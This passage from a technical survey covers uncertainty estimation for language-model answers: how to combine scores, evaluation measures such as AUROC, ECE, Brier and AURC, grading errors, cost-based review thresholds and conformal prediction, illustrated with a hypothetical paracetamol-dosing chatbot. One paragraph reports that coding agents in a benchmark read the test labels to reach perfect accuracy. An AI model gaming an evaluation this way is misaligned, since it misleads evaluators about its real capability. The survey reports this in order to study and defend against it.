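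|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.646 | – | 0.673 | 0.687 | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| SQuAD (reading a passage) | 0.573 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.548 | – | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA was the most reliable method overall. Their calibration results support this, with improvements on three of the four datasets. But CoCoA needed ten extra samples per question and still ranked answers no better than sequence probability on average, and clearly worse in mathematics. Keeping only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy from 61% to 87% on TriviaQA, where 53% of answers were kept, and from 68% to 89% on GSM8K, where 39% were kept. The paper doesn't report results for the same filter using sequence probability,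 so the benefit of the extra samples is unclear.

Combinations tuned on labelled answers have a better record. In Bouchard and Chauhan's first tests, on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the weighted average gave modest results. For Gemini, it ranked first or second by AUROC on four of six benchmarks, but its F1 score was higher than the best consistency method's on only one, at 0.62 compared with 0.58.

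In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained small classifiers on uncertainty scores. They tested two GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models on mathematics, factual questions, reading, code and long answers. The best classifier beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. The gains were about 0.01 to 0.02 in code and reached 0.06 to 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics. About 100 to 200 labelled answers were often enough to train the simpler classifiers. CoCoA was not the best score in any setting.

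Chauhan and colleagues note that they picked the best single score with hindsight, which makes their comparison conservative. But they seem to have picked the best of four classifiers in the same way, which favors the classifiers. They also found that the choice of scores to combine matters a lot. Classifiers that combined only scores computed without token probabilities beat the best of those scores in 19 of 20 settings. The figure was just 11 of 20 for classifiers that used only token probabilities from one answer, as one would expect if entropy, perplexity and similar scores carry mostly the same information.

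Scores from different methods need a common scale before they are combined. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, combined 19 methods on two models, using 100 labelled answers. Taking the largest raw score gave Llama-3-8B a prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of 0.09 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.78 for the best single method. After they converted every score to an estimated chance of being right, a linear combination reached 0.82. Across both models and two question sets, the linear combination improved on the best single method by 0 to 0.04.

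### When signals share a failure or the subject changes

A simple model shows why the gains are usually small. Suppose two scores have the same AUROC, $A$, and follow bell curves with equal spread for right and wrong answers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores within each group, the AUROC of their average is

$$A_{\text{both}} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\right)$$

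where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two scores with an AUROC of 0.75 reach 0.83 together if they are uncorrelated, 0.78 if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.76 if it is 0.9. A weaker score that is wrong in different places can therefore be worth more than a stronger one that mostly repeats the first.

Combining signals can make results worse when all of them fail. Chauhan compared the best judge with a weighted average of the three best scores. The average raised Llama's AUROC from 0.888 to 0.939 on TriviaQA and GPT-4o's from 0.789 to 0.857 on PopQA, but on unanswerable questions it lowered GPT-4o's from 0.511 to 0.451 and Gemini's from 0.501 to 0.408. Combining signals also doesn't solve the problem of questions with several right answers or several readings. Semantic density uses both token probabilities and agreement, yet it was among the methods whose performance fell most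 when Goloburda and colleagues mixed in such questions.

The other risk is a change of subject. When Chauhan and colleagues trained a classifier on one question set and used it on another from the same field, its AUROC fell by at most 0.03 and it still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings. They did not test moving the classifier from mathematics to factual questions, or from one model to another. Althoubi's formula of six signals did no better than agreement alone on new benchmarks, so these larger changes may well eliminate the gain from combining signals.

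A threshold can fail on new data even when the uncertainty scores still rank answers well. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a chosen share of errors, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. For P(True) with Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the average gap was 3.5 percentage points when the threshold was set on TriviaQA and 25.5 points when it was set on school mathematics. The gap for semantic entropy grew less, from 3.5 to 7.3 points. Combining methods through separate rules requires keeping several such thresholds up to date.

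### Choosing the smallest sufficient set

*The DECK Taxonomy*, a conference abstract on the same classification, says that most teams use only a judge. It recommends checking on a small set of labelled answers how often the methods disagree, to find out whether a judge alone leaves gaps. That is a sensible first check, but two scores also disagree when one of them is guessing. Gemini's scores on TriviaQA had the highest disagreement with a judge in Chauhan's study, at 50 to 57% of errors, yet adding a second score to the judge raised the AUROC by only about 0.03. It is safer to count the errors that each addition catches:

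1. Deal with unsuitable questions first. A system for children's doses can ask for a missing weight and refuse questions outside its scope before it computes any score. This matters most for unanswerable questions, where none of the scores worked well.
2. Decide how many errors may get through and how many answers people can review. Without both limits there is no way to tell whether a set of methods is sufficient.
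3. Collect real answers from the intended use, grade them, and compute every score that is available. Bouchard and Chauhan suggest choosing candidates by access and speed. Cross-model disagreement belongs on the list too.
4. Start with the cheapest method and look at the errors it misses. If they vary between samples, add a consistency method. If the model repeats them, more samples won't help, and the better candidates are a second model's answer or a judge with a trusted source.
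5. Compare sets of methods at the same number of reviews. In the Llama example, adding P(True) caught 28 more errors but sent 35 more right answers for review. Requiring more agreement between samples, until consistency alone also sent 93 right answers for review, would probably have caught more errors too, and P(True) is worth having only if it beats that.
6. Keep the smallest set that stays within both limits. Four candidate methods have only 15 possible combinations, so the operator can try them all, including each method alone. If two sets do equally well, the one with fewer methods is cheaper and has fewer thresholds to maintain.
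7. Check the chosen set on graded answers that played no part in the choice, because the best of 15 combinations will partly owe its place to luck.

For a narrow task with clear questions, one method may be enough. If nearly all of a pharmacy chatbot's errors vary between samples, checking whether five answers agree could suffice. If the chatbot repeats half of its errors across samples, no number of samples will meet a strict limit, and the operator has to pay for a second model, a judge or a reference text. If no combination stays within both limits, either people have to review more answers or the system must accept fewer questions.

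## Testing the estimates before deployment

After choosing a set of methods, the operator should test them one last time before launch on fresh questions from the intended use. The best source is logged questions from real users, with personal details removed, because unlike benchmark questions they contain misspellings and leave out information. The finished system should answer them with the same model version, prompt, temperature and reference texts that users will get.

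A random sample will contain few questions of the awkward kinds, so the operator has to add some on purpose and decide beforehand which replies count as right. For the paracetamol chatbot, the rules might be:

| Kind of question | Example | Replies that count as right |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, one right answer | "What is the most I can give per kilogram in one dose?" | 15 milligrams |
| Clear, several right answers | "What single dose suits a child of 15 kilograms?" | Any dose from 150 to 225 milligrams |
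| Unclear | "How much should I give my daughter?" | A request for her weight |
| Unanswerable | "How much did the nurse give him yesterday?" | A statement that the system can't know |

Adding extra unclear questions to the test distorts the overall error rate, so the operator should weight each kind of question by its share of real use. Suppose the system gets 2% of clear questions and 30% of unclear ones wrong. If a quarter of the test questions are unclear, the unweighted error rate is 9%. If only 5% of real questions are unclear, users will see an error rate of 3.4%.

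People who know the subject then grade the replies without seeing the uncertainty scores, because a grader who sees a high score may look harder for a mistake.

### Results for each group

The operator can now compare the scores with the grades, for each kind of question and each subject as well as overall. A score can have a good overall AUROC and still be useless for a small group. In this invented example, the uncertainty score has only two values, high and low:

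| | Adults' doses | Children's doses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong answers with a high score | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Right answers | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Right answers with a high score | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

For children's doses, a tenth of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones get a high score, so a high score doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The overall figure doesn't show this because most of the answers are about adults' doses.

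A score may also only distinguish easy subjects from hard ones. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of 500 easy questions and 50% of 500 hard ones, and every easy question has the same low score and every hard one the same high score. The overall AUROC is 0.78, but within each subject it is 0.5, so the score doesn't help decide which of the hard answers to withhold.

Results for small groups are imprecise. With 10 wrong and 40 right answers, an AUROC of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.7. With ten times as many of each, the interval shrinks to about 0.44 to 0.56. If errors in children's doses matter most, the test set needs enough questions about children's doses, even if such questions are rare in real use.

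### Four measures from ten answers

The table lists ten hypothetical answers in order of confidence. The last column shows the error rate if the system gives that answer and all those above it, and withholds the rest.

| Answer | Confidence | Result | Squared error | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | right | 0.0016 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | wrong | 0.8836 | 0.33 |
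| 4 | 0.92 | right | 0.0064 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 0.0100 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.75 | right | 0.0625 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.70 | wrong | 0.4900 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.65 | right | 0.1225 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.40 | wrong | 0.1600 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | 0.0900 | 0.40 |

The AUROC is 0.79 because, in 19 of the 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer has the lower confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of answers with similar confidence. Each bin $b$ counts in proportion to its number of answers $n_b$, out of $n$ in total:

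$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

With answers 1–5, 6–8 and 9–10 as the bins, the average confidences are 0.94, 0.70 and 0.35, and the accuracies are 0.80, 0.67 and 0. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.15. The result depends on the bins. Ten equal-width bins, a common choice, give 0.22 for the same answers.

The Brier score averages the squared errors in the table, where $c_i$ is the confidence and $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

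$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2$$

The Brier score here is 0.183, and lower is better. Giving every answer a confidence of 60%, the model's overall accuracy, would score 0.24. Almost half of the total squared error comes from answer 3, the one wrong answer given with high confidence. The Brier score needs no bins and reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but a high score doesn't show which of the two is poor.

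A risk-coverage curve plots risk, the error rate among the answers the system gives (the last column), against coverage. It is the most practical of the four measures because it shows how withholding answers changes the error rate. If the limit is a 20% error rate, the system can give six of the ten answers. Withholding more answers can raise the error rate, which is 33% when the system gives only the top three.

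The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.222. A perfect ranking of these answers would give 0.113, and a random one would give 0.40 on average. A more accurate model gets a lower AURC even with a random ranking, so the AURC is only fair for comparing scores on the same answers. It also averages over levels of coverage that the operator would never use, so the curve itself is worth plotting.

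### Good ranking and good calibration

The method that ranks answers best may not be the best calibrated. Among the 11 sampling methods that Wang and Zhang compared, the best calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.120, ranked answers worst, with an average AUROC of 0.756. That method rewords the question several times and checks whether the answers vary with the wording. The method that ranked answers best measures how far other samples contradict the answer. It had an AUROC of 0.783 and an ECE of 0.151.

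The difference in AUROC is small, and the ECE figures should be read with some caution. Many sampling methods produce a raw score instead of a probability, so the researchers had to convert the score before calculating ECE. A different conversion would change the ECE but not the AUROC.

Stated confidence needs no conversion, and it shows the same conflict. When Wang and Zhang asked GPT-5-mini each conversational question five times and averaged its stated confidence, the AUROC improved from 0.68 to 0.73, but the ECE worsened from 0.010 to 0.108. The model was right about 95% of the time, and the confidence it stated in a single response was already close to that, so any disagreement among the samples pulled the average too low.

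Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, used seven measures to compare 16 methods on short answers. These are some of their results for the small open model Qwen3-4B on trivia:

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.858 | 0.535 | 0.485 | 0.393 |
| Sequence probability | 0.847 | 0.217 | 0.206 | 0.401 |
| Stated confidence | 0.731 | 0.201 | 0.246 | 0.404 |

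Of the 16 methods, one was best by AUROC and AURC, another by Brier score and a third by ECE. The method with the best AUROC and AURC is the better starting point for deciding which answers to withhold, despite its very poor ECE, because a correction curve can repair calibration but not ranking.

The reverse case, good calibration with poor discrimination, is more dangerous. For DeepSeek-V3 on the same trivia set, the method with the best ECE, 0.027, had an AUROC of 0.48. A method would get a similar result by giving nearly every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy. An operator who looked only at calibration would choose this method, even though its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

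### Mistakes in the grades

All four measures assume that the grades are correct. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers graded right are really wrong, and a share $b$ of those graded wrong are really right. If these mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, the measured AUROC is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(A_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With $a$ at 5% and $b$ at 15%, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.78. Random mistakes like these make every method look worse than it is, but they don't favour one method over another.

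Grading mistakes do more harm when they depend on the same thing as the uncertainty score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that such mistakes distort comparisons between methods, and show that answer length has this effect in practice. Many papers grade answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and often count an answer as right if it scores at least 0.5. If the reference is "insulin", the reply "The missing hormone is insulin" scores only 0.33 because just one of its five words matches, so the grader marks it wrong. Sequence probability also penalises length, so the long reply gets a higher uncertainty score. The test then counts this correct reply as an error that the method caught.

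Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four question sets, and found that the ranking of the methods changed when they changed only the grader. Answer length, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive with real uncertainty methods under most graders that compare words or embeddings, but came last when language models did the grading. Four people labelled each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them best. An operator can run the same length check with almost no extra work. If length alone looks like a good uncertainty score, someone should grade a sample of long and short answers by hand.

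Language-model graders bring a different risk when the same model is also the judge that supplies the uncertainty score. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong doses, and the model gives 20 of them a low uncertainty score as judge, then marks the same 20 correct as grader. The test would show 80 errors, all caught, although the judge missed 20 of the 100 real errors. Santilli and colleagues expect the effect to be fairly small because such graders seldom err, and a grader with a reference answer will err less often than a judge without one. Related models may share some of the problem. Wang and Zhang used GPT-5.1 to grade answers from four models, including GPT-5-mini. A grader from another developer is safer, once its grades have been checked against human ones.

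### When the reference answer is wrong

Expert answers can be wrong too. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists for *TheoPhysEval*. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists, they learned that the original solutions to these problems contained subtle mistakes, and each corrected solution agreed with the model. The final score was 49 out of 50. An automated check after the final runs also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so the grading key had to allow more than one answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that expert re-grading revealed faulty evaluations in leading physics benchmarks.

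Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the reference is wrong on another 20 that the model gets right. Half of the 40 apparent errors are then correct answers. By the formula above, an uncertainty score with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.70, because it gives low uncertainty to the 20 correct answers that were marked wrong.

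The most useful answers to recheck are those graded wrong despite high confidence. In each case, either the reference answer is wrong or the model has made the kind of error that the operator most needs to know about. But rechecking only the apparent errors can only raise the model's score, because it misses wrong answers that match a wrong reference. Experts should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers graded right. This second check matters more in medicine, where a model may have learned the same outdated dose as the person who wrote the reference answer, than in physics, where two people seldom arrive at the same wrong number by accident.

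### Benchmarks with known probabilities

A real case has only one recorded outcome, so nobody can tell whether 70% was the right confidence for that case. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) solves this with simulated cases in which the rules fix the exact probability. The cases cover peer review, credit risk and a security audit.

In the audit, a worker may have leaked a secret letter through a file name. Half the time, the worker writes the secret letter at a fixed position in the name. Otherwise the letter there is random. The model being tested sees the name and learns that the secret is one of $m$ letters. If the letter at that position is one of them, the probability of a leak is

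$$\frac{1/m}{1/m + 1/26} = \frac{26}{26+m}$$

This is 0.96 if the model has identified the secret letter and 0.76 if it has narrowed it down to eight candidates. The models aren't given the rule and have to infer it from labelled examples. In the main comparison of 16 models, each model got 25 examples.

When Dai and colleagues estimated calibration error within subgroups from observed outcomes, even the true probabilities had an estimated error above zero at every sample size they tried. An error above zero in such a test therefore does not by itself show that a model's estimates are miscalibrated.

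Even a well-calibrated model will usually have an expected calibration error (ECE) above zero because of chance. If 20 answers each have an 80% chance of being right, the share that are right will differ from 80% by about 7 percentage points on average. With 500 answers, the average difference is 1.4 points. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. To account for chance, the operator can simulate outcomes many times from the stated confidences and compute the ECE each time. If the real ECE falls within the usual range of the simulated ones, the test gives no evidence of poor calibration.

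Dai and colleagues also let coding agents read the test labels. Some reached perfect accuracy by looking up the labels, but their predictions scored worse than the best possible against the true probabilities. An operator whose system can search files should therefore store the test labels where the system can't read them.

The simulated cases all use fixed templates and test how well a model forecasts an uncertain outcome. They don't test whether the model's uncertainty is higher on factual questions it gets wrong, so they are better for checking the measures than for approving a dosing chatbot.

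### Admitted doubt and confident errors

A test can also give good results because it counts the wrong thing as an error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. Only 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. In a survey of 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 said hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

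They then re-tested 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detection methods flagged replies that expressed doubt more often than they flagged confident errors. Suppose 100 replies are graded wrong, of which 60 say "I'm not sure" and 40 are confident. A method that flags all 60 doubtful replies and 10 of the confident ones appears to catch 70% of errors, but it catches only 25% of the ones that would mislead a parent.

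The grader should therefore label each answer as right, wrong with doubt expressed, or wrong without doubt expressed. The main AUROC should compare errors made without expressed doubt with right answers. This comparison should include invented answers to unanswerable questions, which Chauhan's test compared only with admissions of ignorance.

The audit paper applies its labels to a question instead of a single reply. It tests each question in many wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt gives the right answer, the original error is labeled a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, the error is labeled a confabulation. If none does but the model expresses doubt at least once, the question counts as expressed uncertainty, even if the original reply was confident. Some of the "uncertain" cases may therefore be confident errors from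 the user's point of view, which makes the detection result a little harder to interpret.

The rewording test is still useful for deciding what to fix, because the methods for reducing errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which probably need outside information. About ten wordings gave nearly the same labels as 30. The word "confabulation" can be confusing because Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that change from sample to sample, almost the opposite of its meaning here.

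### How many answers a rare failure needs

Suppose the system gives $n$ answers in the test and none is wrong. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. Setting the chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model gives 100 answers without an error, the operator can claim an error rate below 3%. Claiming a rate below 1% requires about 300 error-free answers, and a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000. A single error among 300 answers raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the operator would then need about 475 answers in total, with no second error, to claim a rate below 1%.

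Only questions that the system answers count towards $n$. At a coverage of 60%, the operator needs 500 questions to get 300 answers. The bound also holds only for the mix of questions in the test. If only 15 of the 300 answers concern children's doses, and all 15 are right, the error rate on those questions could still be as high as 18%.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the operator fixed the threshold before the test. Ten rewordings of one question provide little more evidence than one question. If the test finds an error and the operator changes the prompt or threshold to remove it, a second run without errors on the same 300 questions doesn't support the 1% claim, so the operator needs to test the system on 300 new questions.

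## Turning estimates into decisions

Once testing has shown that a score is good enough to use, the operator has to decide what the system does when the score is high. For the paracetamol chatbot, the right response depends on the cause:

| Cause of the high score | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | The model never learned the dose for newborns | Look it up in a trusted source, or pass the question to a pharmacist |
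| Unclear question | The parent left out the child's weight | Ask for it |
| Several right answers | 160 and 200 milligrams are both in range | Give the range |
| No possible answer | "How much did the nurse give him yesterday?" | Say that the system can't know, and suggest ringing the nurse |

A system with only one uncertainty score has to treat all four causes of uncertainty alike. Suppose 100 answers a day exceed the threshold, 40 because of knowledge gaps, 30 because the question is unclear, 20 because several answers are right and 10 because nobody could answer. Searching a reference book every time fills the 40 gaps but can't supply the child's weight missing from the 30 unclear questions. Asking the parent a question every time helps with those 30 but delays the other 70. Withholding all 100 answers is safe, but it discards 20 good ones and turns away 30 parents who only had to add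 a weight. A pharmacist could handle all 100, but only 40 need one, so this would take two and a half times the necessary work.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, built a system that chooses between asking the user and looking things up. It measures how much the model's next action varies between readings of a request and within each reading, much as Hou and colleagues did with answers. If the readings lead to different actions, it asks the user. If they agree but the action is still uncertain, it checks a database or the rules. It considers asking first because what to look up may depend on what the user meant. In simulated retail and airline customer service, the system raised the success rate by 4.57 points over the best earlier method, to a still modest 28.17%. It would also look up a dose whenever several doses are right, because these cause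 variation within a reading too, but the unnecessary search would do no harm.

A system needn't ask for a missing detail that wouldn't change its answer. For example, a parent who asks whether paracetamol can be taken with milk doesn't need to give the child's weight. *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, a 2026 paper on preferences, describes a group choosing an apartment. If the same apartment is best whichever way an open preference turns out, the system needn't ask about it. If no apartment fits the budget, asking about preferences can't help, and the system should suggest relaxing a requirement.

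Sometimes the operator's rules are incomplete. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, let a content-moderation model reply that the evidence is inconclusive or that the policy doesn't cover the case. Cases with inconclusive evidence go to senior reviewers, and policy gaps lead to new guidelines. If a chatbot's instructions don't mention premature babies, writing a rule is better than having a pharmacist decide the same question every week.

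### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose an undetected error causes a loss of 100 and a review causes a loss of 5, in any common unit. Releasing an answer with probability $p$ of being wrong then causes an average loss of $100p$. Reviewing it causes a loss of 5, assuming the reviewer catches any error. Review therefore has the lower average loss when $p$ exceeds 5%, or in general when $p > c/L$, where $c$ is the loss from a review and $L$ the loss from an undetected error.

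Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a probability $r$ that the answer is still wrong after review, which changes the rule to

$$p > \frac{c}{L} + r$$

With $r$ at 2%, the threshold rises to 7%. This assumes $r$ is the same for every reviewed answer. If reviewers instead miss a fixed share $m$ of errors, the threshold is $c/\big((1-m)L\big)$, which is 6.25% when they miss a fifth.

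The loss differs between questions, so one threshold rarely suits them all. If the loss from a wrong dose for a newborn is 1,000, the threshold for newborns is 0.5%. To set these losses, an operator could start from a severity scale like the one in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which runs from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic).

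When reviewers can't check every answer above the threshold, they should check those with the largest expected saving, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves. Suppose each review costs 5. Checking an answer with a 4% chance of an error that would cost 500 saves 15 on average, after subtracting the cost of the review. Checking one with a 15% chance of an error that would cost 50 saves only 2.5, so reviewers should check the less uncertain answer first.

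Bachar and colleagues' cost formula adds the full cost of an error when the system misses it and also subtracts that cost when a reviewer catches it. This counts the same saving twice and halves the threshold for sending answers to review, from 5% to 2.5% with the costs above.

The operator can also give the threshold to the model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target in the prompt, with a matching penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$, then answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above $k/(1+k)$. Penalties of 1 and 9 give targets of 50% and 90%, which match the paper's. (The paper also pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Costs of 100 and 5 correspond to a target of 95% and a penalty of 19. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right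 for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow such targets. The operator then needs no separate rule, but has no score to inspect when the model abstains too rarely.

### What miscalibration does to the workload

The 5% rule works only if the stated chances of error are well calibrated. Take 1,000 questions, of which 700 have a true error chance of 1%, 200 of 10% and 100 of 40%. That makes 67 expected errors. The table applies the 5% threshold to three sets of scores, again with perfect reviewers:

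| Stated chances of error | Answers reviewed | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (1%, 10%, 40%) | 300 | 7 | 2,200 |
| A quarter of the true figure (0.25%, 2.5%, 10%) | 100 | 27 | 3,200 |
| Five points too high (6%, 15%, 45%) | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| No review at all | 0 | 67 | 6,700 |

All three sets of scores rank the answers in the same order, so their AUROC is identical. At three minutes per review, reviewing takes 15 hours with the accurate scores and 50 with the inflated ones. The overconfident scores require only 5 hours, but they result in 27 errors.

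Reviewers will also miss some errors. If they miss a fifth of the 60 errors among the 300 reviewed answers, the cost in the first row rises from 2,200 to 3,400. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore treats human review as part of the system under test. The answers a model is unsure about may also be unusually hard for people. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which showing users the AI's confidence did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

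### Conformal prediction

Conformal methods replace the single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantee how often the set contains the right one. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, a paper for the conference EACL, apply one to multiple-choice medical questions with a target of 90%:

1. The model answers each of a set of calibration questions 20 times. The score for a question is 1 minus the share of samples that chose the right option, so 17 right samples out of 20 give 0.15.
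2. The operator sorts these scores and takes as the threshold the value that 90% of them do not exceed.
3. For a new question, the model again answers 20 times. The set contains every option whose own score, 1 minus its share of the samples, is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.65, an option needs at least 7 of the 20 samples to enter the set. If the model chooses 160 milligrams 11 times, 500 milligrams 8 times and another dose once, the set contains 160 and 500 milligrams. The system can release an answer when the set contains one option and call the pharmacist otherwise.

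The guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the new question could just as well have been one of the calibration questions. With 99 calibration questions, the right option's score on the new question is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. If the threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score, the new score is at or below it 90% of the time. Ties can only raise this figure. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model gets larger sets.

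But the 90% is an average over all questions, so it may not hold for each subject or for the sets that contain only one option. If 900 questions concern adults and 100 concern children, coverage of 95% for adults and 45% for children still averages 90%. If a model gives the same wrong dose for a child, such as 500 milligrams, in all 20 samples, the set contains only that dose and looks certain. The guarantee still holds as long as such failures stay within the permitted 10%.

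The usual remedy is a separate threshold for each group, which *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) combines with review costs. This restores coverage for children but can't make the score informative. If the model repeats a wrong dose 20 times out of 20 on 15% of children's questions, the right option scores 1 on all of those. The children's threshold then has to be 1, so the set for every children's question contains every option, and all of these questions go to the pharmacist.

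Average coverage can also miss its target, as Testoni and Calixto found when they tested three models with 70 billion parameters on 870 questions from six specialties. DeepSeek-R1 reached 93.8% coverage with an average of 1.18 options per set, and the medical model OpenBioLLM reached 90.1% with 1.40. Llama-3.1 reached only 85.5%, too large a shortfall to be due to chance, so its calibration and test questions probably differed. OpenBioLLM's 86.2% coverage in infectious diseases could be due to chance, since each specialty had only 145 questions. On 4.6% of questions, Llama never chose the right option in 20 samples, and no threshold below 1 can include an option that the model never gives.

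Changing a model's settings between calibration and use can break the coverage guarantee, even when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied the temperature and numerical precision of eight small models in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. On MMLU-Pro, coverage was 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. When only the calibration settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%. As in the dosing example at the start, a lower temperature shrinks the probability of the less likely options, so a threshold that includes an unlikely option at a high temperature can exclude it at a lower one. The size of the effect varied widely between models and datasets, and coverage sometimes rose.

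Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest safeguard is to calibrate under every setting that might occur and use the largest threshold, though this produces larger prediction sets. When the subject of the questions changes, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. This improved coverage, but the operator first needs a sample of the new questions.

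### Uncertainty in medical questions

*Mind the Gap* also compares ordinary uncertainty scores, on ten open models and 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties. Semantic entropy did best overall, both at ranking answers and at calibration. Here it amounts to entropy over the chosen options, because every question had four. These are Testoni and Calixto's results for two reasoning models on the common specialties:

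| Method | Answers needed | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1 | AUROC, s1.1 | ECE, DeepSeek-R1 | ECE, s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |
| Features of the reasoning | 1 | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Sequence probability | 1 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |

The second method counts the tokens, the questions and the uses of "Wait" in the model's reasoning. A small regression turns these three counts into a confidence score. Its calibration error is low partly because the researchers trained it on graded answers, an unfair advantage over the other methods, which received no such correction. The method is still attractive where drawing ten samples would take too long.

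The best model for one purpose was often poor for another. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest, was right on about half of the obstetrics questions but ranked its answers to them better than any other model did. GPT-4.1 was right about 90% of the time in both cardiology and gastroenterology, but its AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. Some of that gap may be noise, because the model made only around 15 errors in each specialty.

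The calibration figures for OpenAI's models can't be right as printed. In speech-language pathology, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 31% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.50. Its Brier score should then be about 0.21 at best, but the paper reports 0.016 for the average of Brier score and ECE.

The way a patient is described can also shift the score. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added sexual orientation or religion to 2,364 medical questions and found that these details distorted both accuracy and confidence in nine models. Mentioning that a patient was homosexual consistently lowered performance. An operator can check for this by varying such details in test questions where they make no medical difference.

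*When Confidence Fails*, an August 2026 study by Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, tested five models for overconfidence when information is missing. The models answered 500 medical exam questions, first with warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete." According to the abstract, accuracy fell as the warnings grew stronger, but in the results it hardly changed. GPT-4o's stated confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the warnings removed nothing from the questions and a model could safely ignore them.

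In the second test, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer":

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 42.4% |
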